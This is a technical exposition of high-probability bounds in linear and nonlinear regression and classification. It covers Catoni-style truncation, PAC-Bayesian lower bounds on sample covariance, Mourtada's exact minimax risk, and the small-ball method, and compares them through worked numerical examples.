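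R(β̂) − R(β*) ≤ [(1 + η) tr(Λ) + c(η) ‖Λ‖ ln(3/δ)] / ((1 − a)²n),

where c(η) = (2 + η)(4 + 3η)/(4η). The sample size must be at least 49h²(d + 2 ln(6/δ))/a², so that the covariance bound holds, and it must also be of order δ^(−2/q) or larger. For independent noise Λ is σ²I. With d = 20, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.5 the numerator is then 58σ², compared with a mean of 20σ² for n‖Z̄‖².

Daniel Hsu, Sham Kakade and Tong Zhang had proved a comparable bound for bounded covariates and sub-Gaussian noise when n is much larger than d ln d. Jean-Yves Audibert and Olivier Catoni had assumed that (v′X)² never exceeds a fixed multiple of v′Σv. According to Oliveira, his bound appears to be the first of optimal order to assume only finitely many moments of X and Y.

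The requirement that n grow like δ^(−2/q) reflects a weakness of least squares itself. If the only covariate is the constant 1, β̂ is the sample mean of Y, which a single extreme response can move far from β*. Exponential confidence under weak moment assumptions requires a different estimator.

### Truncation functions

Catoni's remedy is to pass the data through a function ψ like the one that capped the squares of log-concave data. It is close to x near zero and grows slowly, or not at all, for large |x|. The requirement is that

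−ln(1 − x + x²/2) ≤ ψ(x) ≤ ln(1 + x + x²/2) for all x.

Such functions exist because (1 + x + x²/2)(1 − x + x²/2) = 1 + x⁴/4 ≥ 1, so the lower curve never rises above the upper one. One example equals x − x³/6 for |x| ≤ √2, 2√2/3 for x > √2, and −2√2/3 for x < −√2.

For any Y with a finite second moment, the upper bound on ψ gives E[exp(ψ(λY))] ≤ 1 + λE[Y] + λ²E[Y²]/2. By the exponential method, the estimator (1/(nλ)) Σᵢ ψ(λYᵢ) exceeds E[Y] by more than λE[Y²]/2 + ln(1/δ)/(nλ) with probability at most δ. The lower bound on ψ similarly limits how far the estimator falls below E[Y]. With the best λ, the error is at most √(2E[Y²] ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

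For δ = 0.001 this error is 3.7√(E[Y²]/n). At the same total failure probability of 0.002, Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the ordinary sample mean by 22.4 standard deviations of that mean. However, λ depends on δ and on a bound for E[Y²], so the analyst has to choose both beforehand.

The change-of-measure inequality extends the estimate to vectors, an approach that Catoni and Ilaria Giulini developed in 2017 for vectors, matrices and least squares. Let X have mean m and let G = E[XX′]. With the same prior and smoothing distributions as for the length of a random vector, apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to

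Z(θ) = Σᵢ ψ(λθ′Xᵢ) − n ln(1 + λθ′m + λ²θ′Gθ/2).

The smoothed truncated average, divided by λ, then exceeds v′m by at most (√tr(G) + √(2t‖G‖))/√n for all unit v at once, with probability at least 1 − exp(−t). If ψ is odd, using −v in place of v gives the matching lower bound on the same event. Choosing the vector m̂ whose projections v′m̂ fit these averages best, in the worst direction, at most doubles the error:

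‖m̂ − m‖ ≤ 2(√tr(G) + √(2t‖G‖))/√n.

Apart from the factor 2, this is the bound for the length of a Gaussian vector with covariance G/n, although X needs only two finite moments. With the cubic ψ, the averages over Gaussian noise have explicit formulas.

For regression, Audibert and Catoni (2011) truncated differences of losses. For each pair of candidates β and b, they apply the truncation function ψ to λ[(Y − X′β)² − (Y − X′b)²] and sum over the data. They then choose the β that minimises the maximum of this sum over b.

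Taking differences of losses helps because most of the noise cancels. If b = β* and u = β − β*, the difference is (X′u)² − 2eX′u, which has mean u′Σu. For independent noise its second moment is at most h²(u′Σu)² + 4σ²u′Σu, so it shrinks along with the mean. With λ = 1/(4σ²) and small u, the penalty, λ/2 times the second moment, is only about half of the mean. The remaining deviation term has order (d + ln(1/δ))/(nλ), which gives an excess risk of order σ²(d + ln(1/δ))/n. The dependence on 1/δ is now logarithmic, and the noise need not have exponential moments. Oliveira notes that the constants in their analysis depend on the same h as his own theorem, and that the estimator requires solving a non-convex optimisation problem.

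### More covariates than observations

When d exceeds n, Σ̂ is singular, so no positive lower bound can hold in every direction, but one can still hold for sparse vectors. Oliveira applies his theorem to each set of s covariates and takes a union bound over the sets. This replaces d + 2 ln(2/δ) with s + 2 ln(2/δ) + 2 ln N, where N is the number of sets. For a million Gaussian covariates, s = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the guaranteed factor is 0.38.

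A short lemma carries the bound from sparse vectors to all vectors. Scale the covariates so that each diagonal entry of Σ̂ is 1, and suppose that v′Σ̂v ≥ (1 − a)v′Σv whenever v has at most s non-zero entries. Then every x satisfies

x′Σ̂x ≥ (1 − a)x′Σx − (|x₁| + … + |x_d|)²/(s − 1).

To prove the claim, let |x|₁ be the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, and draw s independent corners of the cross-polytope of radius |x|₁, choosing the signed axis of coordinate j with probability |x_j|/|x|₁. Their average v has mean x and at most s non-zero entries, so v′Av ≥ 0 for A = Σ̂ − (1 − a)Σ. The mean of v′Av is (1 − 1/s)x′Ax plus a term of at most |x|₁²/s, because the diagonal entries of A are at most 1. Rearranging gives the claim. The distribution of v is again a smoothing distribution centred at x.

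The main application is the lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If only k coefficients of β* are non-zero and the penalty is suitable, then with high probability the absolute values of the lasso's error entries outside those k positions sum to at most three times the sum inside them. The subtracted term is small once s is a large enough multiple of k. With Gaussian noise and heavy-tailed covariates, Oliveira obtains an excess risk of order σ²k ln(d)/n, provided that Σ is not close to singular on vectors that satisfy this inequality. His guarantee holds for one fixed set of k positions, not for all sets at once, which is enough for a single regression problem.

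### The expected risk

A bound that holds with probability 1 − δ does not limit the excess risk in the remaining cases. If Σ̂ is almost singular there, the expected excess risk can be infinite. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2020) determines when that happens.

He fixes the distribution of X, lets β* be arbitrary, and assumes the noise has mean zero and variance at most σ² given X. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case expected excess risk that any estimator can achieve. In coordinates with Σ = I, it equals (σ²/n)E[tr(Σ̂⁻¹)], and ordinary least squares attains it for every distribution of X. The minimax risk is infinite if n < d or if X lies in some hyperplane through the origin with positive probability.

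The minimax risk can be far from typical behaviour. Suppose the d ≥ 2 coordinates of X are independent random signs. Then h is at most √3, so Oliveira's theorem applies. But the first two coordinates sum to zero with probability 1/2, so with probability 2⁻ⁿ they do so in every observation and Σ̂ is singular. This event alone makes the minimax risk infinite, even at n = 100,000, where it will never occur in practice.

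When the minimax risk is finite, it also equals σ²E[L/(1 − L)]. Here L = X′_{n+1}(Σᵢ XᵢXᵢ′)⁻¹X_{n+1} is the leverage of the last of n + 1 observations, which measures how strongly that observation's response affects its own fitted value. The n + 1 leverages add up to d, so L has mean d/(n + 1), and Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound of σ²d/(n − d + 1) on the risk for every covariate distribution. With Gaussian covariates, the risk is σ²d/(n − d − 1). For n = 100 and d = 20, the bound is 0.247σ² and the Gaussian risk is 0.253σ², so the Gaussian risk is close to the smallest possible.

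For upper bounds, Mourtada assumes a small-ball condition at every scale. In coordinates with Σ = I, there are constants C ≥ 1 and α in (0, 1] such that P(|v′X| ≤ u) ≤ (Cu)^α for every unit v and every u > 0. If n ≥ 6d/α, the smallest eigenvalue of Σ̂ satisfies

P(λ_min(Σ̂) ≤ u) ≤ (C′u)^(αn/6) for 0 < u < 1, with C′ = 3C⁴ exp(1 + 9/α).

The bound requires no upper-tail assumption beyond a finite covariance. Its exponent is optimal up to a constant factor, because for d ≥ 2 the probability is at least (0.025u)^(n/2) for every distribution. But for Gaussian data, C = α = 1 and C′ is about 66,000, so the bound is nontrivial only for u below 0.000015. With n = 120 and d = 20, it shows that the probability of an eigenvalue below one millionth is at most 10⁻²³.

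The proof needs very narrow smoothing distributions. To detect an eigenvalue of size u, the trace term has to be of order u too, so the width γ of the noise has to be about √u. Gaussian noise of that width has a divergence of order d/u. Mourtada instead uses uniform distributions on spherical caps of radius γ around v, with the uniform distribution on the sphere as the prior, and the divergence is then at most d ln(1 + 2/γ), or about (d/2) ln(1/u). By symmetry, averaging θ′Σ̂θ over a cap gives

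(1 − φ)v′Σ̂v + φ tr(Σ̂)/d, with φ ≤ dγ²/(d − 1).

The small-ball condition gives E[exp(−s(θ′X)²)] ≤ C^α s^(−α/2). With s = 1/u, the n observations contribute (αn/2) ln(1/u) to the exponent. This exceeds the divergence when n is a large enough multiple of d/α, whereas for Gaussian noise the term d/u would exceed it as u goes to zero. Truncating X controls the trace and accounts for part of the loss in the final exponent, αn/6.

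If also E‖X‖⁴ ≤ κd², Mourtada bounds the minimax risk for large enough n by

(σ²d/n)(1 + 8C′κd/n).

The leading term is exact. The correction has the right order in d/n, but for 20 Gaussian covariates it exceeds the leading term until n passes roughly 12 million. He proves a similar bound for ordinary least squares when the linear model is wrong. That bound has a correction of order √(d/n) and requires a fourth-moment condition on every projection.

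### Nonlinear and bilinear regression

Least squares for a nonlinear model usually leads to a non-convex problem. Bahmani studies observations yᵢ = fᵢ⁺(x*) − fᵢ⁻(x*) + ξᵢ, where fᵢ⁺ and fᵢ⁻ are known convex functions, x* is the unknown parameter and ξᵢ is noise. His estimator x̂ maximises

a₀′x − (1/n) Σᵢ max{fᵢ⁺(x) − yᵢ, fᵢ⁻(x)},

a concave function that standard algorithms handle efficiently. The vector a₀ must approximate the average of ½(∇fᵢ⁺ + ∇fᵢ⁻) at x*, and Bahmani calls access to such a vector his strongest assumption.

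Accuracy depends on the lower bound for qᵢ(v) = ½|gᵢ′v| that served earlier as an example of smoothing, where gᵢ is the difference of the two gradients at x*. As before, m is the smallest mean of q over the unit vectors of interest. Suppose that the average of the qᵢ(v) is at least (1 − ε/2)m for all these v and that a₀ has error at most (1 − ε)m/2. Convexity and the optimality of x̂ then give

(1 − ε/2)m‖x̂ − x*‖ ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ |ξᵢ| + ((1 − ε)/2)m‖x̂ − x*‖,

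so the error is at most 2/m times the average size of the noise. Without noise the recovery is exact. With random noise this bound does not shrink as n grows, unlike the σ²d/n of linear least squares, although Bahmani indicates how to sharpen it in that case.

For the uniform lower bound he smooths the truncated process ln(1 − r + r²/2) with r = min(αq(v), 1) for a scale α > 0, which is −ψ(αq(v)) for one of Catoni's truncation functions. Because q is an absolute value and not a square, two moments suffice where Oliveira needs four. The condition is √(E[q²]) ≤ bE[q] in every direction, for some constant b. Let M be the largest mean of q over the unit vectors of interest, and define the effective dimension as Γ²/M², with Γ² = ¼E‖g‖² as before. Bahmani proves that the average of qᵢ(v) is at least (1 − ε) times its mean for all v of interest, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

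n ≥ C max{b² ln(2/δ), (M/m)(Γ²/M²)} (M/m)² b² ε⁻⁴

for a universal constant C. The effective dimension is never more than a constant multiple of d. The factor ε⁻⁴, where Oliveira has ε⁻², corresponds to the earlier n^(−1/4) rate for Lipschitz processes.

In bilinear regression, yᵢ is the product of a linear measurement of one unknown vector and a linear measurement of another. The identity 4pq = (p + q)² − (p − q)² puts this into the required form. Multiplying one vector by a number and dividing the other by it leaves the data unchanged, so Bahmani excludes directions close to this rescaling. For Gaussian measurements the ratio M/m is then at most about 2, b is at most π/2, and the effective dimension is between 0.39d and 1.65d, where d is the total length of the two vectors. Given a good a₀, a number of noiseless measurements proportional to d + ln(1/δ) is therefore enough to recover both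 vectors exactly, up to rescaling. Bahmani computes a₀ from the leading eigenvector of a matrix built from the data, and his guarantee for that step holds when n is of order d ln d.

### Learning a kernel from input and output functions

The same lower-tail problem arises when the unknown is a function. Zhang, Wang and Lu (2025), in *Minimax rate for learning kernels in operators*, estimate a kernel φ from pairs of random input functions u and noisy observations of outputs such as ∫φ(s)u(x − s)ds. The output is linear in φ, so this is a least-squares problem with infinitely many coefficients.

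The normal operator plays the role of Σ, and its quadratic form at φ is the mean squared size of the output. Its eigenvalues μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … tend to zero, which makes the problem ill-posed because noise overwhelms the components of φ with small eigenvalues. Zhang and colleagues fit φ using only the first k eigenfunctions, and set the estimate to zero if the smallest eigenvalue of the empirical k × k matrix is too small.

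They use the PAC-Bayes theorem with uniform distributions on spherical caps, following Mourtada, to show that this rarely happens. Their assumption is a fourth-moment condition with ratio h² on the size of the output, which holds with h² = 3 for Gaussian inputs and the convolution above. For n pairs,

P(λ_min ≤ μ_k/4) ≤ h²μ₁²/n + exp( k ln(20(μ₁ + 1)/μ_k) − nμ_k/(4h²(μ₁ + μ_k)) ).

The first term comes from a crude bound on the trace and is only polynomially small. If the eigenvalues μ_j decrease like j^(−2r) and the coefficients c_j of φ satisfy the smoothness condition Σ_j μ_j^(−s)c_j² ≤ L², the squared bias is of order k^(−2rs) and the variance is of order k^(1+2r)/n. Balancing the two gives a mean squared error of order n^(−2rs/(2rs+2r+1)), or n^(−2/5) for r = s = 1. If the eigenvalues decrease exponentially, the rate is n^(−s/(s+1)). Zhang and colleagues prove that no estimator can improve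 on either rate.

Oliveira's theorem for positive semidefinite matrices would give a stronger eigenvalue bound here. It compares each direction with its own mean, so the ratio μ₁/μ_k does not appear, and every eigenvalue of the empirical matrix is at least half its expected value once n ≥ 196h²(k + 2 ln(2/δ)). For k = 10, μ_j = j⁻², h² = 3 and δ = 0.05, this condition requires about 10,000 pairs, whereas the exponential term above falls below 1 only after about 100,000. Both bounds lead to the same rates, since the best k grows slowly enough with n for both to be negligible.

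## The small-ball method compared

Oliveira's lower bound relies on a fourth-moment assumption. Koltchinskii and Mendelson (2013), in *Bounding the smallest singular value of a random matrix without concentration*, used a counting argument to bound the same quadratic form from below under weaker assumptions. Mendelson (2014), in *Learning without Concentration*, then built a general theory of least squares on this argument, now known as the small-ball method.

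### Counting large projections

For a fixed direction u, the sum Σᵢ (Xᵢ′u)² is at least ξ² times the number of samples with |Xᵢ′u| ≥ ξ. That number has a binomial distribution, so it rarely falls far below its mean. Very large observations do no harm, because each counts only once. The argument needs only a lower bound on the probability that |X′u| reaches ξ. For an index set T of directions, let

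Q(ξ) = inf_{u ∈ T} P(|X′u| ≥ ξ).

The small-ball condition requires that Q(ξ) > 0 for some ξ > 0, which means that no projection is too likely to land in a small interval around zero.

Tropp (2014), in *Convex recovery of a structured signal from independent random linear measurements*, gives the uniform version in a convenient form. Let ε₁, …, εₙ be independent random signs and let

W = E[sup_{u ∈ T} h′u], with h = (1/√n) Σᵢ εᵢXᵢ.

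This width is √n times the Rademacher complexity of the linear functions with coefficient vectors in T. For any ξ > 0 and t > 0, with probability at least 1 − exp(−t²/2),

inf_{u ∈ T} (Σᵢ (Xᵢ′u)²)^{1/2} ≥ ξ√n Q(2ξ) − 2W − ξt.

### Symmetrisation and contraction

The proof starts from one direction. The root mean square of the numbers Xᵢ′u is at least the mean of |Xᵢ′u|, which is at least ξ times the fraction of samples with |Xᵢ′u| ≥ ξ. It remains to show that this fraction is not much below Q(2ξ) for any u in T. Let D be the largest shortfall,

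D = sup_{u ∈ T} [P(|X′u| ≥ 2ξ) − (1/n) Σᵢ 1{|Xᵢ′u| ≥ ξ}],

where 1{·} equals 1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise. Replacing one sample changes D by at most 1/n. The bounded differences inequality, which applies to any function of independent variables with this property, then gives D ≤ E[D] + t/√n with probability at least 1 − exp(−2t²). Tropp uses the weaker exp(−t²/2), so one could halve the last term of the theorem.

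The gap between ξ and 2ξ makes room for a continuous function. Let φ(x) be 0 for |x| ≤ ξ, 1 for |x| ≥ 2ξ, and linear in |x| between. It lies between the two indicators, so

E[D] ≤ E[sup_u (1/n) Σᵢ (E[φ(X′u)] − φ(Xᵢ′u))].

Symmetrisation replaces the unknown mean by random signs εᵢ. We draw a second, independent sample X̃₁, …, X̃ₙ and write E[φ(X′u)] as the average of φ(X̃ᵢ′u) over that sample. Moving this average outside the supremum can only increase the bound. Swapping Xᵢ and X̃ᵢ does not change the joint distribution, so we may multiply each difference φ(X̃ᵢ′u) − φ(Xᵢ′u) by εᵢ. Splitting the differences into two sums gives the upper bound 2E[sup_u (1/n) Σᵢ εᵢφ(Xᵢ′u)].

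Contraction then removes φ. The function ξφ is zero at zero and has slope at most 1. Take one index i, write x(u) = Xᵢ′u, and let a(u) be the rest of the sum. Averaging over εᵢ turns the supremum into

½ sup_{u,v} [a(u) + a(v) + ξφ(x(u)) − ξφ(x(v))] ≤ ½ sup_{u,v} [a(u) + a(v) + |x(u) − x(v)|].

Exchanging u and v leaves a(u) + a(v) unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value. The right-hand side is then what we would have got with x(u) in place of ξφ(x(u)). Repeating this for every i gives E[D] ≤ 2W/(ξ√n). Multiplying the resulting lower bound on the fraction by ξ√n proves the theorem.

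The small-ball method does not use an upper bound on the quadratic form, the requirement that blocked the net argument. The truncated function φ is bounded, and the data themselves enter only through W.

### The Gaussian example

Take the earlier example of 20 standard Gaussian covariates, 100,000 observations and 95% confidence, with T the whole unit sphere. Then h is a standard Gaussian vector, so W is its expected length, 4.42, and t = √(2 ln 20) = 2.45. The product ξQ(2ξ) is largest at ξ ≈ 0.376, where it equals 0.170. The theorem gives

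(Σᵢ (Xᵢ′u)²/n)^{1/2} ≥ 0.170 − (8.83 + 0.92)/316 ≈ 0.139,

and squaring gives 0.019. The small-ball bound therefore guarantees about 2% of the true quadratic form, where Oliveira's theorem guarantees 80%.

Most of the loss would remain with infinitely many samples. Counting every projection above a threshold as if it equalled the threshold, and every other one as zero, keeps at most 33% of the variance of a Gaussian variable. The gap between ξ and 2ξ reduces this to 8.3%, and passing from squares to absolute values reduces it to 2.9%. Koltchinskii and Mendelson avoid the last of these losses by counting squares directly. An inequality inside their proof gives, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2t²),

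inf_{u ∈ T} (1/n) Σᵢ (Xᵢ′u)² ≥ ξ² (Q(2ξ) − 4R/ξ − t/√n),

where R is the Rademacher complexity of the same functions with absolute values around the sum. In the example this guarantees 5.0%.

Tropp derives a much sharper result for Gaussian matrices from a comparison inequality of Yehoram Gordon. With probability at least 1 − exp(−t²/2), the left-hand side of the small-ball theorem is at least √(n − 1) − w − t, where w is the value of W for Gaussian data. *Restricted Eigenvalues Beyond Gaussian Width* (2026) also compares the two inequalities.

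| Bound | Guaranteed share of the true quadratic form |
|---|---|
| Small-ball theorem, Tropp's form | 0.019 |
| Koltchinskii and Mendelson, with squares | 0.050 |
| Oliveira | 0.80 |
| Gordon, Gaussian data only | 0.96 |

The ranking is different for small samples. The small-ball bound becomes positive at about 3,300 observations and Oliveira's at about 4,000, but between those sample sizes the small-ball guarantee is a tiny fraction of 1%.

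### Rates and constants in least squares

The bound on the excess risk of least squares contains the factor 1/(1 − a)², where 1 − a is the guaranteed share. This factor is about 2,700 for a share of 0.019 and 1.6 for a share of 0.80. Both methods give the rate σ²d/n, because the share stays above a positive constant once n is a large enough multiple of d. But the small-ball theorem needs about 80 million observations to guarantee the accuracy that Oliveira's theorem guarantees with 100,000.

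Mendelson's argument for general convex classes shows why a poor constant is harmless for rates. Let F be a closed convex class of functions, let f* be its best predictor under squared loss, and let e = Y − f*(X). For any f in F, the empirical risk of f minus that of f* is

(1/n) Σᵢ (f − f*)²(Xᵢ) − (2/n) Σᵢ eᵢ(f − f*)(Xᵢ).

The empirical excess loss of f over f* is the sum of a quadratic average and a noise term, and it is at most zero when f is the empirical minimiser. If the quadratic average is at least c‖f − f*‖², where ‖·‖ is the root mean square under the true distribution, and the noise term is smaller than that in absolute value, then f cannot be the minimiser. Any fixed c > 0 is enough, since changing c changes only the distance from f* at which the quadratic term exceeds the noise term.

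Two radii therefore determine the error bound. Let r₁ be the smallest radius r at which the Rademacher complexity of the differences f − f* with ‖f − f*‖ ≤ r is at most a small multiple of r. The small-ball bound holds beyond r₁. Let r₂ be the smallest radius r at which, with high probability, the supremum of the signed average over the same differences, with each sign multiplied by eᵢ, is at most a small multiple of r². Mendelson proves that ‖f̂ − f*‖ ≤ 2 max(r₁, r₂) if all differences f − g of functions in the class satisfy the small-ball condition relative to ‖f − g‖. Because the class is convex, the bounds on the sphere of radius r around f* extend to all functions in the class outside it.

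The noise affects only r₂, so the bound improves as the noise shrinks. One example is the class of linear predictors with d coefficients whose absolute values sum to at most R, with independent bounded covariates of variance 1 and independent noise of size σ. Once n is above a multiple of d², an older theorem for bounded functions gives a squared error of order R²d/n, whatever σ is. Mendelson obtains σ²d/n, which is zero when there is no noise. The older proof requires a two-sided bound and loses the dependence on σ when it applies contraction to the squared loss.

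### Moments and zeros

Oliveira's premise implies the small-ball condition. If √(E[(v′X)⁴]) ≤ h v′Σv, the Paley–Zygmund inequality gives, for 0 < s < 1,

P(|v′X| ≥ s√(v′Σv)) ≥ (1 − s²)²/h².

A similar bound holds with p moments for any p > 2, or if the root mean square of v′X is at most a constant times E|v′X|. The small-ball condition can also hold without a finite fourth moment. For example, the multivariate Student distribution with three degrees of freedom has an infinite fourth moment, so h is infinite and Oliveira's theorem does not apply. After scaling to identity covariance, with d = 20 and n = 100,000 as before, the small-ball theorem still guarantees that the sample quadratic form is at least 0.7% of the population quadratic form.

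Koltchinskii and Mendelson do better for such data by using all thresholds instead of one. An average of squares is the integral over s > 0 of 2s times the fraction of samples with |Xᵢ′u| > s. The sets {x : |x′u| > s} are unions of two half-spaces, and their VC dimension is at most a constant times d, which makes the fractions accurate for all u and s together. With identity covariance and P(|X′u| > s) ≤ L/s^q for every unit u, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance is, up to constants depending on L and q, at least

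- 1 − c√(d/n) if q > 4,
- 1 − c√(d/n) ln^{3/2}(n/d) if q = 4,
- 1 − c((d/n) ln(n/d))^{(q−2)/q} if 2 < q < 4.

For the Student example, q = 3 and the exponent is 1/3. These bounds approach 1, unlike the one-threshold bound. With exactly four finite moments, Oliveira's theorem is better by the logarithmic factor.

A PAC-Bayesian proof does not have to use fourth moments. Bahmani's lower bound on the average of |Xᵢ′v| needs only the assumption Koltchinskii and Mendelson make, that the root mean square of X′v is at most a constant times its mean absolute value. For the Student distribution with three degrees of freedom, the square of E|X′v| is 4/π² ≈ 0.41 times the variance. As n grows, the share of the variance that his bound guarantees therefore approaches 41%, compared with 1.3% for the small-ball theorem in Tropp's form.

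A projection can be exactly zero with positive probability without violating either premise. If the coordinates are independent random signs, the sum of the first two is zero half the time, but otherwise it is ±2, which the count includes. The method needs very large samples when a variable is almost always zero. Take the earlier covariate that equals h or −h with probability 1/(2h²) each and is otherwise zero, with h = 100. The small-ball probability is 1/10,000, and the theorem gives a vacuous bound at 95% confidence until n reaches about 600 million. Oliveira's theorem needs about 4 million observations, and about 30,000 are enough to make it 95% likely that at least one is non-zero. The bounded differences inequality gives the same bound for a count with tiny variance as for a count of fair coin flips, so the required n grows like h⁴ instead of h². Tropp warns that the method suits "spiky"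 data poorly and names matrix completion, where each observation reveals one entry of a matrix, as a problem the method may not handle without improvement.

Like Oliveira's theorem, the small-ball theorem does not control the expected risk of least squares, because its failure probability cannot fall below exp(−nQ(2ξ)²/2). Mourtada's PAC-Bayesian eigenvalue bound does control the expected risk, because it assumes the small-ball inequality at every scale, while Koltchinskii and Mendelson assume it at only one. Under that condition, with no fourth-moment assumption, the expected excess risk is at most a constant times σ²d/n, but the constant is about 130,000 for Gaussian covariates.

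Other refinements are meant to sharpen the constants or weaken the assumptions. Mendelson (2017), in *Extending the small-ball method*, obtains lower bounds with a share close to 1 and drops the uniform small-ball condition. *Minimax Linear Regression under the Quantile Risk* (2024) bounds the quantiles of the relative shortfall, which is one minus the smallest eigenvalue after scaling to identity covariance. Its lower bound is asymptotic, and its nearly matching upper bound holds for finite samples. *Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (2016) uses a related "witness" condition for generalised Bayesian posteriors, which are the Gibbs posteriors of PAC-Bayesian theory. This condition excludes predictors that with high probability do no worse than the best one but are much worse on average because of rare events. The small-ball condition does not involve Y, so either condition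 can hold without the other.

### Cones and other structured sets

The small-ball theorem applies to any set of directions, and W depends on the set. Tropp uses this to recover a vector with few non-zero entries from n < d linear measurements, by minimising the sum of the entries' absolute values among vectors that fit the data. The error then lies in a cone. If the measurement noise has length at most η, the error has length at most 2η divided by the theorem's infimum over unit vectors in that cone. For Gaussian measurements and s non-zero entries, W² is at most 2s ln(d/s) + 2s.

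For a million coefficients of which ten are non-zero, W is at most 15.8, compared with 1,000 for the whole sphere, and the small-ball bound becomes positive at about 37,000 measurements. Oliveira's route through sparse vectors needs at least roughly 840,000. Unit vectors in the cone can have entries whose absolute values sum to 2√10, so the subtracted term in his lemma is as large as 40/(s′ − 1), where s′ is the sparsity level at which he applies his theorem. The best s′ is around 130, and the union bound over all sets of that size is why his result requires so many measurements. Bahmani's theorem also allows any part of the sphere, but his Gaussian noise spreads over all d dimensions, so its sample size does not shrink with the cone.

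The main difficulty in a small-ball proof is often bounding W. For sub-Gaussian projections, Tropp uses generic chaining and Talagrand's majorising measure theorem to bound W by a constant times the Gaussian width, which is the value of W for standard Gaussian data. *Low-Rank Matrix Recovery via Heavy-Tailed Quadratic Sampling* (2026) bounds the norm of the signed matrix sum with recent covariance estimation theorems, because the usual covering arguments rely on sub-Gaussian concentration, which is unavailable in its setting. PAC-Bayesian arguments also prove covariance estimation theorems of this kind. *Stable Phase Retrieval* (2025), on recovering a signal from the magnitudes of its measurements, uses the small-ball method for one set of matrices and a separate lower isometry property for another.

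The term W in the small-ball bound depends on the distribution of the data, and in general one cannot replace it by the Gaussian width. In 2015, Arindam Banerjee, Sheng Chen and Vidyashankar Sivakumar asked whether the small-ball condition alone implies a lower bound of the form c₁n − c₂w² on the smallest value of Σᵢ (Xᵢ′u)² over u in the index set, where w is the set's Gaussian width. Zhao (2026) shows in *Small-Ball Marginals Do Not Control Restricted Eigenvalues by Euclidean Gaussian Width* that it does not. For every n, Zhao constructs a heavy-tailed distribution in dimension 4ⁿ + 1, with fixed small-ball constants, and a convex cone on which the quadratic form vanishes in some direction with probability at least 1 − exp(−2ⁿ).

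The same effect occurs with random signs and a finite index set. Let X have first coordinate ε₀ and further coordinates εⱼ/b for j = 1, …, 4ⁿ, with b > 0 small, and let uⱼ be the unit vector in the direction e₀ + b eⱼ, where e₀ and eⱼ are coordinate vectors. Then X′uⱼ is proportional to ε₀ + εⱼ, which is 0 or ±2 with probability 1/2 each, so the small-ball condition holds uniformly. The Gaussian width is at most b√(2 ln 4ⁿ), which we can make as small as we like by shrinking b. But each uⱼ gives zero on all n samples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and there are 4ⁿ of them, so the chance that none does is (1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^{4ⁿ} ≤ exp(−2ⁿ). Tropp's theorem still holds because W is close to √n here, which makes the theorem's lower bound negative. The covariance of X is far from a multiple of the identity, and Zhao notes that assuming identity covariance, or light upper tails, gives a different problem that is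 still meaningful.

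## Classification with margins

The Gaussian smoothing of unit vectors that was used to bound eigenvalues and quadratic forms also gives a generalisation bound for linear classifiers. The 0–1 loss makes this harder than least squares because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the classifier's boundary, so a tiny change in the classifier's direction can make a correct prediction wrong. An example's margin measures how much the direction can change before the prediction becomes wrong.

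### The Gibbs predictor of a linear classifier

Let the labels be +1 and −1. A linear classifier with weight vector w predicts the sign of w′x. Rescaling w or x does not change the prediction, so we can take w to have length 1 and define the normalised margin of an example as

γ(x, y) = y w′x/‖x‖.

The margin is the cosine of the angle between w and yx, and it is positive when the prediction is right. A margin of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, so an example with this margin is nearly perpendicular to w.

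Take the prior N(0, I) and the posterior N(μw, I) for some μ > 0. The divergence is μ²/2. A draw from the posterior has the form θ = μw + g with g standard Gaussian, and

yθ′x/‖x‖ = μγ(x, y) + y g′x/‖x‖.

The last term is a standard Gaussian variable for every x. In this section, Q(t) is the probability that such a variable exceeds t. The Gibbs predictor therefore misclassifies the example with probability Q(μγ(x, y)), and the binary-kl form of the PAC-Bayes theorem gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

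kl( (1/n) Σᵢ Q(μγᵢ), E_ρ[R] ) ≤ (μ²/2 + ln(2√n/δ))/n

for all w and μ at once, where γᵢ is the margin of training example i. The analyst may choose μ after seeing the data, with no grid. This is possible because the sign of θ′x ignores the length of θ. Up to scale, N(μw, I) is N(w, I/μ²), so μ sets the width of the noise, and the prior N(0, I) represents the same distribution over classifiers as N(0, I/μ²).

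Suppose that there are 50,000 training examples, all with margin 0.1, and that δ = 0.05.

| μ | Divergence | Training error of the Gibbs predictor | Bound on its risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 0.0228 | 0.039 |
| 30 | 450 | 0.0013 | 0.0136 |
| 40 | 800 | 0.00003 | 0.0163 |

The best μ is about 32, which gives a bound of 0.0131. If all the margins were 0.05, μ = 60 would give the same training error as μ = 30 does here, but the divergence would be four times as large and the bound would be 0.041.

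The bound does not depend on the dimension of x. In a million dimensions, the noise g has length about 1,000 while μw has length 30, so a typical draw θ is almost perpendicular to w. It still agrees with w on 99.87% of the training examples, because the prediction on each example depends on only one projection of the noise. The prior and posterior differ only along w, so the other directions add nothing to the divergence.

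Langford and Shawe-Taylor (2002), in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*, used a slightly different posterior. It equals the prior in every direction perpendicular to w, and along w it is the part of the standard Gaussian distribution above μ. Its divergence is ln(1/Q(μ)), which is 454.3 at μ = 30, and their bound also comes to 0.0136 in the example. They report improving earlier margin bounds by a factor of (ln n)² in the sample size, with constants of 9 or 18 where the earlier ones were 1,000 or unstated. Their theorem leaves the best μ implicit. McAllester (2003), in *Simplified PAC-Bayesian Margin Bounds*, solved the minimisation over μ explicitly, which allowed him to compare the result with older margin bounds, and found it significantly tighter.

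The choice of prior is not entirely arbitrary, since the Gaussians N(0, λI) are the only distributions that have independent coordinates and are unchanged by rotation, as Langford and Shawe-Taylor prove. The value of λ does not matter here.

### Back to a single classifier

Nobody would use the Gibbs predictor when w itself is available. For linear classifiers, the way back to w can be very short. If w misclassifies an example, the margin is at most zero and Q(μγ) is at least 1/2. So the 0–1 loss of w never exceeds twice the error probability of the Gibbs predictor, and

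R(w) ≤ 2E_ρ[R].

In the example, this is 0.027. The factor of two already applied to majority votes weighted by ρ, but such a vote generally differs from the trained predictor. Here the noise is symmetric about μw, so the vote always agrees with w.

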